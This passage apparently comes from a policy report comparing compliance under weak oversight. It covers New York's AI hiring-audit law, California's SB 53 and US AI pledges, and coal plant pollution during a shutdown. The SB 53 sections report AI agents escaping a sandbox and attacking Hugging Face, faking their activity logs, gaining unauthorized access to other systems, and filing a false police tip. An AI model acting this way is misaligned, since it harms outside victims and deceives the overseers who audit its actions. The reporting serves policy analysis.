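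Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding the audits. The city has no public register of them, so the researchers searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and the websites of auditing firms, where one audit sometimes led them to several more. Some audits were slide presentations or web pages, and the researchers had to copy some tables by hand. One report disappeared from its website before they had properly saved it, so they had to leave it out. An ordinary applicant has little chance of finding these documents, and a city official checking for violations would face much the same search.

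Gerchick and colleagues also noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year, so at least some employers evidently kept complying after a year in which the city had done very little. We don't know how many others let their audits expire, and overwriting the old files makes it harder to find out. Columbia News Service reported that 25 companies had posted audits and that two later removed them. Those two may have stopped complying or stopped using the tools.

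Published audits can also understate bias. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. Missing data can also hide bias, since many applicants don't state their sex or race. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also rejects 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true selection rate for women is 45 in 140, and the ratio falls to 0.64. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for missing data, they found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule.

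*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

### How the city enforced the law

The city was open about its light enforcement. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources to enforce the law, and that it would continue with an "education-first approach". She also said it had not received a significant number of complaints. An employer's lawyer who read this in June 2025 would have had little reason to expect an inspection.

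The department had received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). That low number is poor evidence of how many employers comply, because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software scored them. An employer that ignores the law completely may therefore be less likely to attract a complaint than one that sends the notice but botches the audit.

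Complaining was also difficult. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline. According to RiskTemplate, only three reached the right department, eight went to the state Labor Department, and in one the caller was told to complain to the employer. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also reports a 75% failure rate and quotes the Comptroller's overall verdict that enforcement was "ineffective".

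The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. One company can have several violations, so the number of companies involved may be well below 17.

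All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so employers that had published nothing were not reviewed. In the deterrence model, firms that tried to comply were therefore more likely to be inspected than firms that did not try, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

A rough calculation shows that employers had little to fear from complaints. Suppose the law covered only the 391 employers in the student study, and every complaint led to the maximum fine for a full year, $546,500. With one complaint a year, each employer's expected fine would be $546,500 divided by 391, or about $1,400. These assumptions overstate the expected fine, yet even that amount would be unlikely to pay for an independent statistical audit. Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, and *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case can cost far more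 than the city's fines.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This claim is weak because the department had barely looked. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits and checks on whether employers renew them each year. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, to study why there were so few complaints or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had flagged.

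It is unclear what power the department had to look for violations. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors concluded proactive enforcement is allowed. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations but does not specify how the department should find them. However, the department needs no special power to read company websites, and it could have done much more of that.

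### What has happened since the audit

As of early December 2026, no fine under Local Law 144 has been confirmed. One vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says the city issued its first penalties in late 2025, but DLA Piper's January account of the law's enforcement mentions none. The state auditors described enforcement actions as rare, so there may have been a few. The city is not known to have conducted a proactive review in 2026, and the latest known count of published audits ended in November 2024.

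The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI in an autumn speech, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

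Employers have heard warnings of stricter enforcement before. In January DLA Piper said they might face "a new phase of stringent enforcement", and in April RiskTemplate told employers who treated the law as optional that this would change in 2026. Both sell compliance help, which gives them a commercial reason to stress the risk. Employers that ignored the warnings have so far seen no publicized fine.

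If the department does start fining employers, researchers could repeat the 2024 search. Audit reports from employers that had none before would suggest that fines work, especially if the increase came soon after the first fine. Researchers would also have to check whether those employers had only recently started using hiring tools.

### Low compliance without a fall

New York never had a period of strong enforcement, so the case cannot show that compliance fell when oversight weakened. Low numbers in the first months could also reflect employers not knowing about the new law, a shortage of auditors or the narrow definition of a covered tool. The shortage becomes a less convincing explanation over time, but without a newer count nobody can tell whether more employers now comply.

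A legal duty and considerable press attention were not enough to make publication common among large employers. Still, dozens of reports appeared even though the city posed almost no threat to employers who published nothing, so those who did publish must have had reasons other than the city's fines. Vendors have a commercial reason to arrange audits, because an employer cannot lawfully use a covered tool without one.

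Outsiders found training-content summaries for about two-thirds of the AI models they listed in the EU, but found bias audits for only 4.6% of employers in New York. The EU's larger fines should not get credit for the whole difference, because the two groups were not chosen in the same way. Released AI models are public, so researchers can list the ones that need a summary. In New York, they had to include employers that the law may not have covered.

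### City agencies that report their own AI tools

City agencies also use AI, and the city relies largely on them to report their tools. In 2023 the State Comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. A follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three earlier recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. As of April, the city was still developing its process for assessing AI risks, and agencies were not reporting their tools clearly.

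The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns about them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments were voluntary. Unlike private employers, city agencies answer to the government that wants the information, so the city could demand it without first proving that a company falls under the law. The lack of a full list suggests that fear of fines is only part of the problem. Agencies may not know which of their programs count as AI, and the Comptroller found that they still disagreed about the definition.

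The city answered that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) presents in the report as evidence of its commitment to transparency. It may be right, but the number would also rise if agencies used more AI and reported the same fraction of it. Only an independent check of what agencies use could distinguish between these explanations.

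The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. In July, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for the office, but by late August it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

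## Voluntary pledges in the United States and California's frontier AI law

In 2023, the leading US developers made voluntary safety pledges to the White House, and an executive order soon required them to send the government reports on the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left only the pledges. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. As of early December 2026, the state is not known to have fined anyone under this law, though a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking it.

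The evidence is too limited to tell whether developers became less careful once federal oversight ended. It does show that outsiders, including state officials, often couldn't find out whether a developer was complying.

### The White House pledges

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight pledges to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their pledges.

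*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

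The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports work out to about 17%.)

A low score is weak evidence of a broken promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Just one of the eight pledges was about public reporting, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default.

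Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. This roughly fits the deterrence model, which predicts that firms facing no fine will keep the promises that are easy to keep or help them sell. But some pledges were also a poor fit for some companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten, several of which mainly use or adapt models built by others.

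### After the executive order

The revocation in January 2025 ended the duty to report, so a developer that then stopped sending reports broke no rule. Wang and colleagues point out that the pledges remained. The scores describe a single date, 20 days before the revocation, so they can't show whether developers kept the pledges less well under a government that had less interest in them. To find out, someone would have to score the same companies again on the same indicators.

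The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team before and after the revocation, grades developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Developers may have disclosed less because the government had stopped asking. However, the 2025 edition used different criteria and added low-scoring companies such as xAI, so the average might have fallen anyway.

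Competition is another possible cause. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, and R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. A US developer that published less in 2025 may have been hiding its methods from rivals, and comparing 2024 with 2025 can't separate the two explanations.

Developers were already publishing safety reports late while the order was in force. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its safety report in August. After the revocation, Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two cases are too few to establish a trend.

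### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models and work with outsiders, which they are then legally required to follow. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

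The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the qualifying causes, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

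The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer with the extra duties. The EU's maximum fine would be about 15 times as high for the smallest of these developers, and the gap is much wider for larger ones. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $5 million in sales. Skipping the safeguard would save $4 million even if the state were certain to catch and fine the developer. A developer that thinks only about money would need another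 reason to comply, such as the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or fines for many violations at once.

The public can read the frameworks but not the incident reports. The law firm ZwillGen says the state will publish its first anonymized summary of incidents only after 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the news site Mission Local reported, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

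### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying risks. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

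OpenAI answered that the high rating alone did not trigger the safeguards. In its reading, a model also needed long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

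Even if OpenAI's reading is right, applying it requires a judgment about how autonomous the model is. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this and had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged how autonomous the model was. New York's employers have similar freedom when they decide whether the city's audit law covers their hiring software.

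The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is not known to have announced any decision since. Confidentiality may be necessary during an investigation, but it leaves other developers with little idea how likely the state is to act.

The second accusation, in September, was easier for outsiders to check. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. The maximum fine is $3 million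 if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing rating does.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may also have made the ratings without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether its framework promised to publish them. Neither dispute has led to a penalty, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI complied.

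### How long incidents stayed hidden

Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, in order to measure how well they could hack. The agents then reached the internet through an unknown flaw in an internal service, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI revealed its role within a week. It says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. A letter to OpenAI from several states, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice the attack for a week. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by then the attack was over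 and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI had earlier warnings, as it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

Other incidents took much longer to become public. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five developers, gives the dates of several press reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date of the Australian incident, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the one in Philadelphia.

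| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May 2026 | Around early September, from Reuters | Three months or more |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal | June 2026 | 23 September | Three months |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July, and OpenAI's role within a week | Days |
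| Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July 2026 | October | Two to three months |

The delay was shortest when the victim noticed the attack and announced it. The other three incidents became public only after the Hugging Face attack had led developers and journalists to look for similar cases. Other incidents probably remain undisclosed. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but it later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of fewer than a quarter of them. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have searched less thoroughly than those that have.

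SB 53 did little to shorten these delays. A state official told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover the German incident or several in which Anthropic's and Meta's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. No official ruling on the Australian and Philadelphia incidents is known, but the law probably didn't require a report on them because neither is known to have injured anyone.

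The state's view of the Hugging Face attack is debatable. One kind of reportable incident occurs when a model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, and an outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Kodama and Chen explain that the law exempts behavior in tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The state could reply that the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that an attack on one company's servers does not.

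The 15-day limit also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer with poor internal monitoring can take months to notice a serious incident and still report it on time. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from January 2027, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to California's law.

These delays measure how well developers watched their models and how openly they reported problems. They don't show whether either got worse when oversight lapsed, because no comparable record exists from before the executive order ended.

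### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California eventually acted, but mainly through older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at about the same time (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

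On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on violations of other laws, so the case may still involve SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, the last allegation would also describe a violation of SB 53.

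OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

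The suit probably makes developers more worried about being sued if an attack harms another company. It may do less to encourage compliance with duties such as publishing risk ratings, where a violation has no obvious victim and the state has not visibly punished anyone.

### Developers change their own promises

A developer can also withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. Critics cited this decision in a November open statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

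The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reports. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and every competitor could use it to excuse the same decision. Weaker federal oversight may have made these decisions easier, but competition alone could explain them.

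SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules and change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum as adopting any safety plan, being honest about it and changing it as needed. Developers could therefore comply fully while their safety standards fall. To detect this, researchers would have to save each version of a developer's framework and compare the commitments in it, as well as check whether the developer follows them.

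After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Several states were demanding answers by then, so these announcements may owe more to political pressure than to SB 53.

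### Outside assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies gave outside experts more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

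Assessors like these could notice problems that the state would never find in published documents. In the deterrence model, they raise the chance that someone detects a violation. But they can't impose fines, so they deter a developer only if their reports lead the state, customers, investors or the company's own managers to act.

An earlier review shows how much the agreed scope matters. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what its agents had done. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report included many details about the agents, such as that about 700 of them had joined the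 attack, but little about whether OpenAI had acted responsibly.

Banks can't dismiss their examiners, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to have outside auditors. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls SB 53 a first step and says California still needs stronger independent evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Until a law requires access for outside auditors, they will have it only as long as developers are willing to grant it.

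## Coal plants during the 2018–19 US government shutdown

For 30 days in the winter of 2018–19, a budget dispute kept most federal pollution inspectors at home, though pollution limits remained in force. The air around coal-fired power plants held about 15% to 20% more particles than usual, and pollution returned to normal after the inspectors went back to work. There was no detectable rise in two gases that smokestack sensors measure continuously. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, conclude that the plants cut back their particle controls while the inspectors were away.

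Unlike in the AI cases, enforcement was well established both before and after the lapse, so this case can show both a fall in effort and a recovery.

### What stopped and what continued

The government shut down on 22 December 2018 over funding for a wall on the Mexican border, a dispute unrelated to power plants. The EPA had enough money to work for another week, so its furlough lasted from 29 December to 27 January. Its working staff fell from more than 14,000 to fewer than 1,000, according to the 2020 draft of the study by Zhang and colleagues.

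Most of the EPA's roughly 600 inspectors and other compliance staff were on furlough, according to *Shutdown Means E.P.A. Pollution Inspectors Aren’t on the Job* (Davenport, 2019), a New York Times report that Pulse Uganda reprinted. In 2017, the agency carried out about 225 inspections a week, some of them unannounced. The furlough also stopped the work of experts who check companies' own emission reports for violations.

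Davenport said in PBS NewsHour's *With much of the EPA closed, industrial safety and pollution inspections* that plant owners knew no federal inspector would come for the foreseeable future. Unlike AI developers in the EU, the owners could only guess when enforcement would resume.

The lapse was partial, because state and local inspectors kept working. Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Misleading’: The New York Times Omitted Key Details About EPA’s Shutdown Woes* reports that states carry out most inspections. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states inspected 30,368 facilities in 2018 and the EPA inspected 1,232. Unnamed EPA officials told the conservative-leaning outlet that the agency does most of its inspections in spring and summer anyway.

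Two former EPA officials disagreed about how companies would respond to the shutdown. Jeffrey Holmstead, who lobbies for coal companies and electric utilities, told Davenport that a few firms might think they could get away with more, but most would not take advantage. Cynthia Giles, who had run the EPA's enforcement division under President Obama, wondered whether violations would rise because companies knew nobody was watching.

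### How the researchers measured the change

Zhang and colleagues found usable data for 204 of the 233 power plants in the mainland United States that burned only coal. Sensors in these plants' smokestacks measure sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides and send the figures to the EPA automatically, so reporting continued during the furlough.

The researchers had no such daily record for particles, so they used NASA satellite readings of aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much the particles in a column of air dim the light passing through it. A higher number means more haze. For each plant and day, they averaged the readings within three kilometers of the plant.

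Because the furlough affected every plant at once, the researchers compared each plant with itself on the same dates in the five previous winters. Leaving out the controls, their difference-in-differences estimate is

$$\hat\beta = (H_1 - H_0) - (\bar H_1 - \bar H_0).$$

Here $H_1$ is the average haze from 29 December to 27 January in the shutdown winter, and $H_0$ is the average in the weeks before. The barred terms are the same averages for the five earlier winters. If haze usually falls by 0.02 in January but fell by only 0.005 in the shutdown winter, the estimated rise is 0.015. Subtracting $H_0$ matters because the whole winter might have been hazier than usual for reasons that began before the furlough.

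The researchers also adjusted for rain, temperature, humidity, wind and how much electricity each plant generated. A cold week in which plants burned more coal should therefore not look like a response to the missing inspectors.

### Particles rose and the two gases did not

Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns* reports that haze around the plants measured 0.018 to 0.022 higher than expected during the furlough, and that the US average is 0.1 to 0.15. In Resources' *Pumping Up Pollution During Government Shutdowns, with Neha Khanna and Ruohao Zhang*, Zhang says the increase was 15% to 20% and began as soon as the furlough did.

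| Pollutant | How the EPA usually tracks it | Equipment that removes it | Change during the furlough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | On-site inspections and samples that people collect by hand | Electrostatic precipitator | Haze up about 15% to 20% |
| Sulfur dioxide | Sensors in the smokestack, day and night | Flue gas desulfurization | No detectable rise |
| Nitrogen oxides | Sensors in the smokestack, day and night | Selective catalytic reduction | No detectable rise |

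The two gases are a useful comparison for particles because they come from the same plants on the same days. Anything that made the plants dirtier in general should have raised all three pollutants. Wittenberg (2025), in *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, explains that a plant can cut back the equipment that controls particles while still running the equipment that controls the gases.

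The comparison works better for nitrogen oxides than for sulfur dioxide. In the draft, the estimated rise in nitrogen oxides was only about 1%, and the margin of error makes a rise of more than about 5% unlikely. For sulfur dioxide, the estimated rise was roughly 3% to 6%, and the data can't rule out 10%. The sulfur dioxide estimates are weaker evidence of an increase than those for particles, but they don't show that sulfur dioxide stayed flat.

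Continuous measurement may not be the only reason the gases stayed under control. Khanna told Resources that plants trade permits for them. A plant that emits an extra ton has to buy another permit or has one fewer to sell, whether or not inspectors are at work. The contrast therefore probably reflects both the sensors and the permit price of every ton they record.

### Why plants could react so quickly

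A plant can't install or remove pollution equipment in a few days, but it can change how it runs the equipment it has. An electrostatic precipitator uses static electricity to pull particles out of the exhaust before it leaves the smokestack. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) explain in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* that the device consumes electricity, so a plant saves money by turning it down. The plant can turn it back up when inspectors return.

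When the expected fine falls, a plant has reason to cut any cost it can cut immediately, but it has already paid for the precipitator. During the furlough, plants would probably have complied much better with a rule that only required them to buy a device than with one that imposed a daily cost.

Nobody saw a plant turn its precipitator down, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations. If plants had switched to cheaper, dirtier coal, their carbon dioxide emissions should have changed, because different coals emit different amounts for the same heat. Emissions did not change detectably. If plants had started up old, inefficient units, they should have produced less electricity from the same heat, and they did not.

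The test for dirtier coal is imperfect because coal with more ash can produce more particles without giving off noticeably more carbon dioxide. However, few plants could have changed their supply in a month, since they usually keep a large pile of coal on site and buy under long contracts.

The published abstract says the researchers "confirm" that plants temporarily reduced their pollution control, but Wittenberg quotes the study itself as calling this "our best guess". "Best guess" seems more accurate, because the researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Maintenance logs or records of the precipitators' electricity use could settle the question.

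It is also unclear how much money plants could have saved by not running their pollution controls. By the draft's estimate, running a scrubber costs an average plant about $23,000 a day. But a scrubber mainly removes sulfur dioxide, which did not rise detectably, and a precipitator may cost much less to run.

### After the inspectors returned

Zhang told Resources that particle pollution "quickly dropped back down to a normal level" once inspectors returned to work. If so, coal plants' emissions fell about as fast as they had risen, which makes sense if the plants only had to turn their pollution-control equipment back up.

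The draft's figures could fit a recovery that took several weeks, although the researchers conclude that plants restored their effort immediately. When they extended their data by 57 days, to 25 March 2019, haze over the added days averaged 0.006 above the comparison, a third of the increase during the furlough. A second version covers only the first four weeks after the furlough and uses December alone as the starting point. In that version, haze was still 0.013 above the comparison, or about 60% of the increase. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, so an immediate recovery also fits the data.

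The threat of inspection may have mattered more than the inspections themselves. Eric Schaeffer, who worked in EPA enforcement during the 21-day shutdown of 1995–96, told Davenport that inspections took time to return to full speed afterwards because staff had to reschedule everything. If the same happened in 2019, many plants cleaned up before any federal inspector could have reached them, which would be an example of general deterrence.

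Average particle pollution rose above its usual level within a month, despite years of earlier enforcement. Residual deterrence and habit therefore can't have been strong at every plant, but they may have been strong at most, because the average does not show how many plants contributed to the rise. If haze doubled around one plant in six and did not change around the rest, the average would rise by about 17%. Holmstead could then have been right that most operators would not take advantage of the furlough, but wrong that it would make little difference.

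### How far to trust the result

Satellite haze is an imperfect measure of a plant's emissions because cars, wood stoves and other factories also contribute to it. If a plant produces a share $s$ of the haze around it and its emissions rise by a proportion $r$, the haze rises by $sr$, assuming nothing else changes. Haze rose by 15% to 20%, so a plant that produces half of the haze must have raised its emissions by 30% to 40%, and one that produces a tenth must have raised them by 150% to 200%. If the plants caused the whole increase, their particle emissions therefore probably rose by more than the commonly stated 15% to 20%.

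Such large increases are physically possible. If a precipitator that normally catches 99% of particles slips to 98%, the amount leaving the smokestack doubles. But some of the haze may have come from nearby refineries and chemical factories, which had also lost their federal inspectors. The study would count any extra pollution from them as coal pollution. That pollution would still be evidence that firms comply less when nobody is checking, but not that coal plants in particular do.

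The satellites also missed most days because of clouds, snow and bright ground. In the draft's winter data, only about 18% of a plant's daily records include a haze reading, or around five readings per plant during the furlough. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the gaps are random, but there are too few readings to conclude much about any single plant or day.

The range of 15% to 20% understates the uncertainty. Its two ends are separate estimates, one using a baseline that starts in October and the other a baseline that starts in December, and each has its own margin of error. According to the draft, the lower estimate is compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 2% to 29%.

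Even this margin may be too narrow, because there was only one furlough winter. A spell of still, hazy weather can affect dozens of plants at once, so 204 plants do not provide 204 independent tests. The weather controls help but can't capture everything. The researchers looked for a national event in January 2019 that could have affected all the plants and found none, though they acknowledge they cannot test for one confined to the furlough.

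They also ran placebo tests that moved the furlough to earlier dates in the same winter, when inspectors were at work and no effect should appear. With the furlough moved to 1–28 December, haze was 0.011 below the comparison. The researchers treat this as no effect because it isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. But it is half the size of the main result and in the opposite direction, which suggests that haze can drift by a fair amount without any change in oversight. An unusually clean December would also make January look worse by comparison.

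One of the fake furloughs ran from 22 to 28 December, when much of the government had closed but the EPA was still open. A rise in haze that week would have suggested some other effect of the shutdown. There was no significant rise, but the margin of error was about twice the size of the main result, so the test would probably not have detected one.

A comparison between counties gives better support. Zhang told Resources that particle pollution rose around plants in counties that met national air quality standards but hardly changed around plants in counties that did not. The federal government requires a cleanup plan where air fails the standards, and state and local rules there are often stricter, so those plants still had reason to worry about an inspection during the furlough. A nationwide change in the weather would probably have affected both groups of counties, although the groups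 also differ in many ways besides oversight.

The county results also help explain why the effect was large. If states do most of the inspecting, the furlough should have lowered the overall chance of an inspection only slightly. In the deterrence model, a slight drop leads to a large response only if a firm is already near its tipping point. Perhaps operators in cleaner counties had little to fear from their state and worried mostly about the EPA. They may also have overestimated how much oversight had stopped, since news reports focused on the federal inspectors.

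Plants can pollute more without breaking the law. Zhang would not comment on whether the plants had done so illegally, but said that a violation had become more likely, according to Truthout's *How Government Shutdowns Leave Polluting Legacies*, reprinted from the magazine Grist. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2024) cut the particle limit by two-thirds, to a level that the vast majority of coal units had already reached. If most plants were already near that level in 2019, many could have doubled their emissions and stayed within the old limit. The study therefore measures plants' effort to control pollution, which may fall well before a firm breaks a rule.

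### The 2025 shutdown and the dispute over particle monitors

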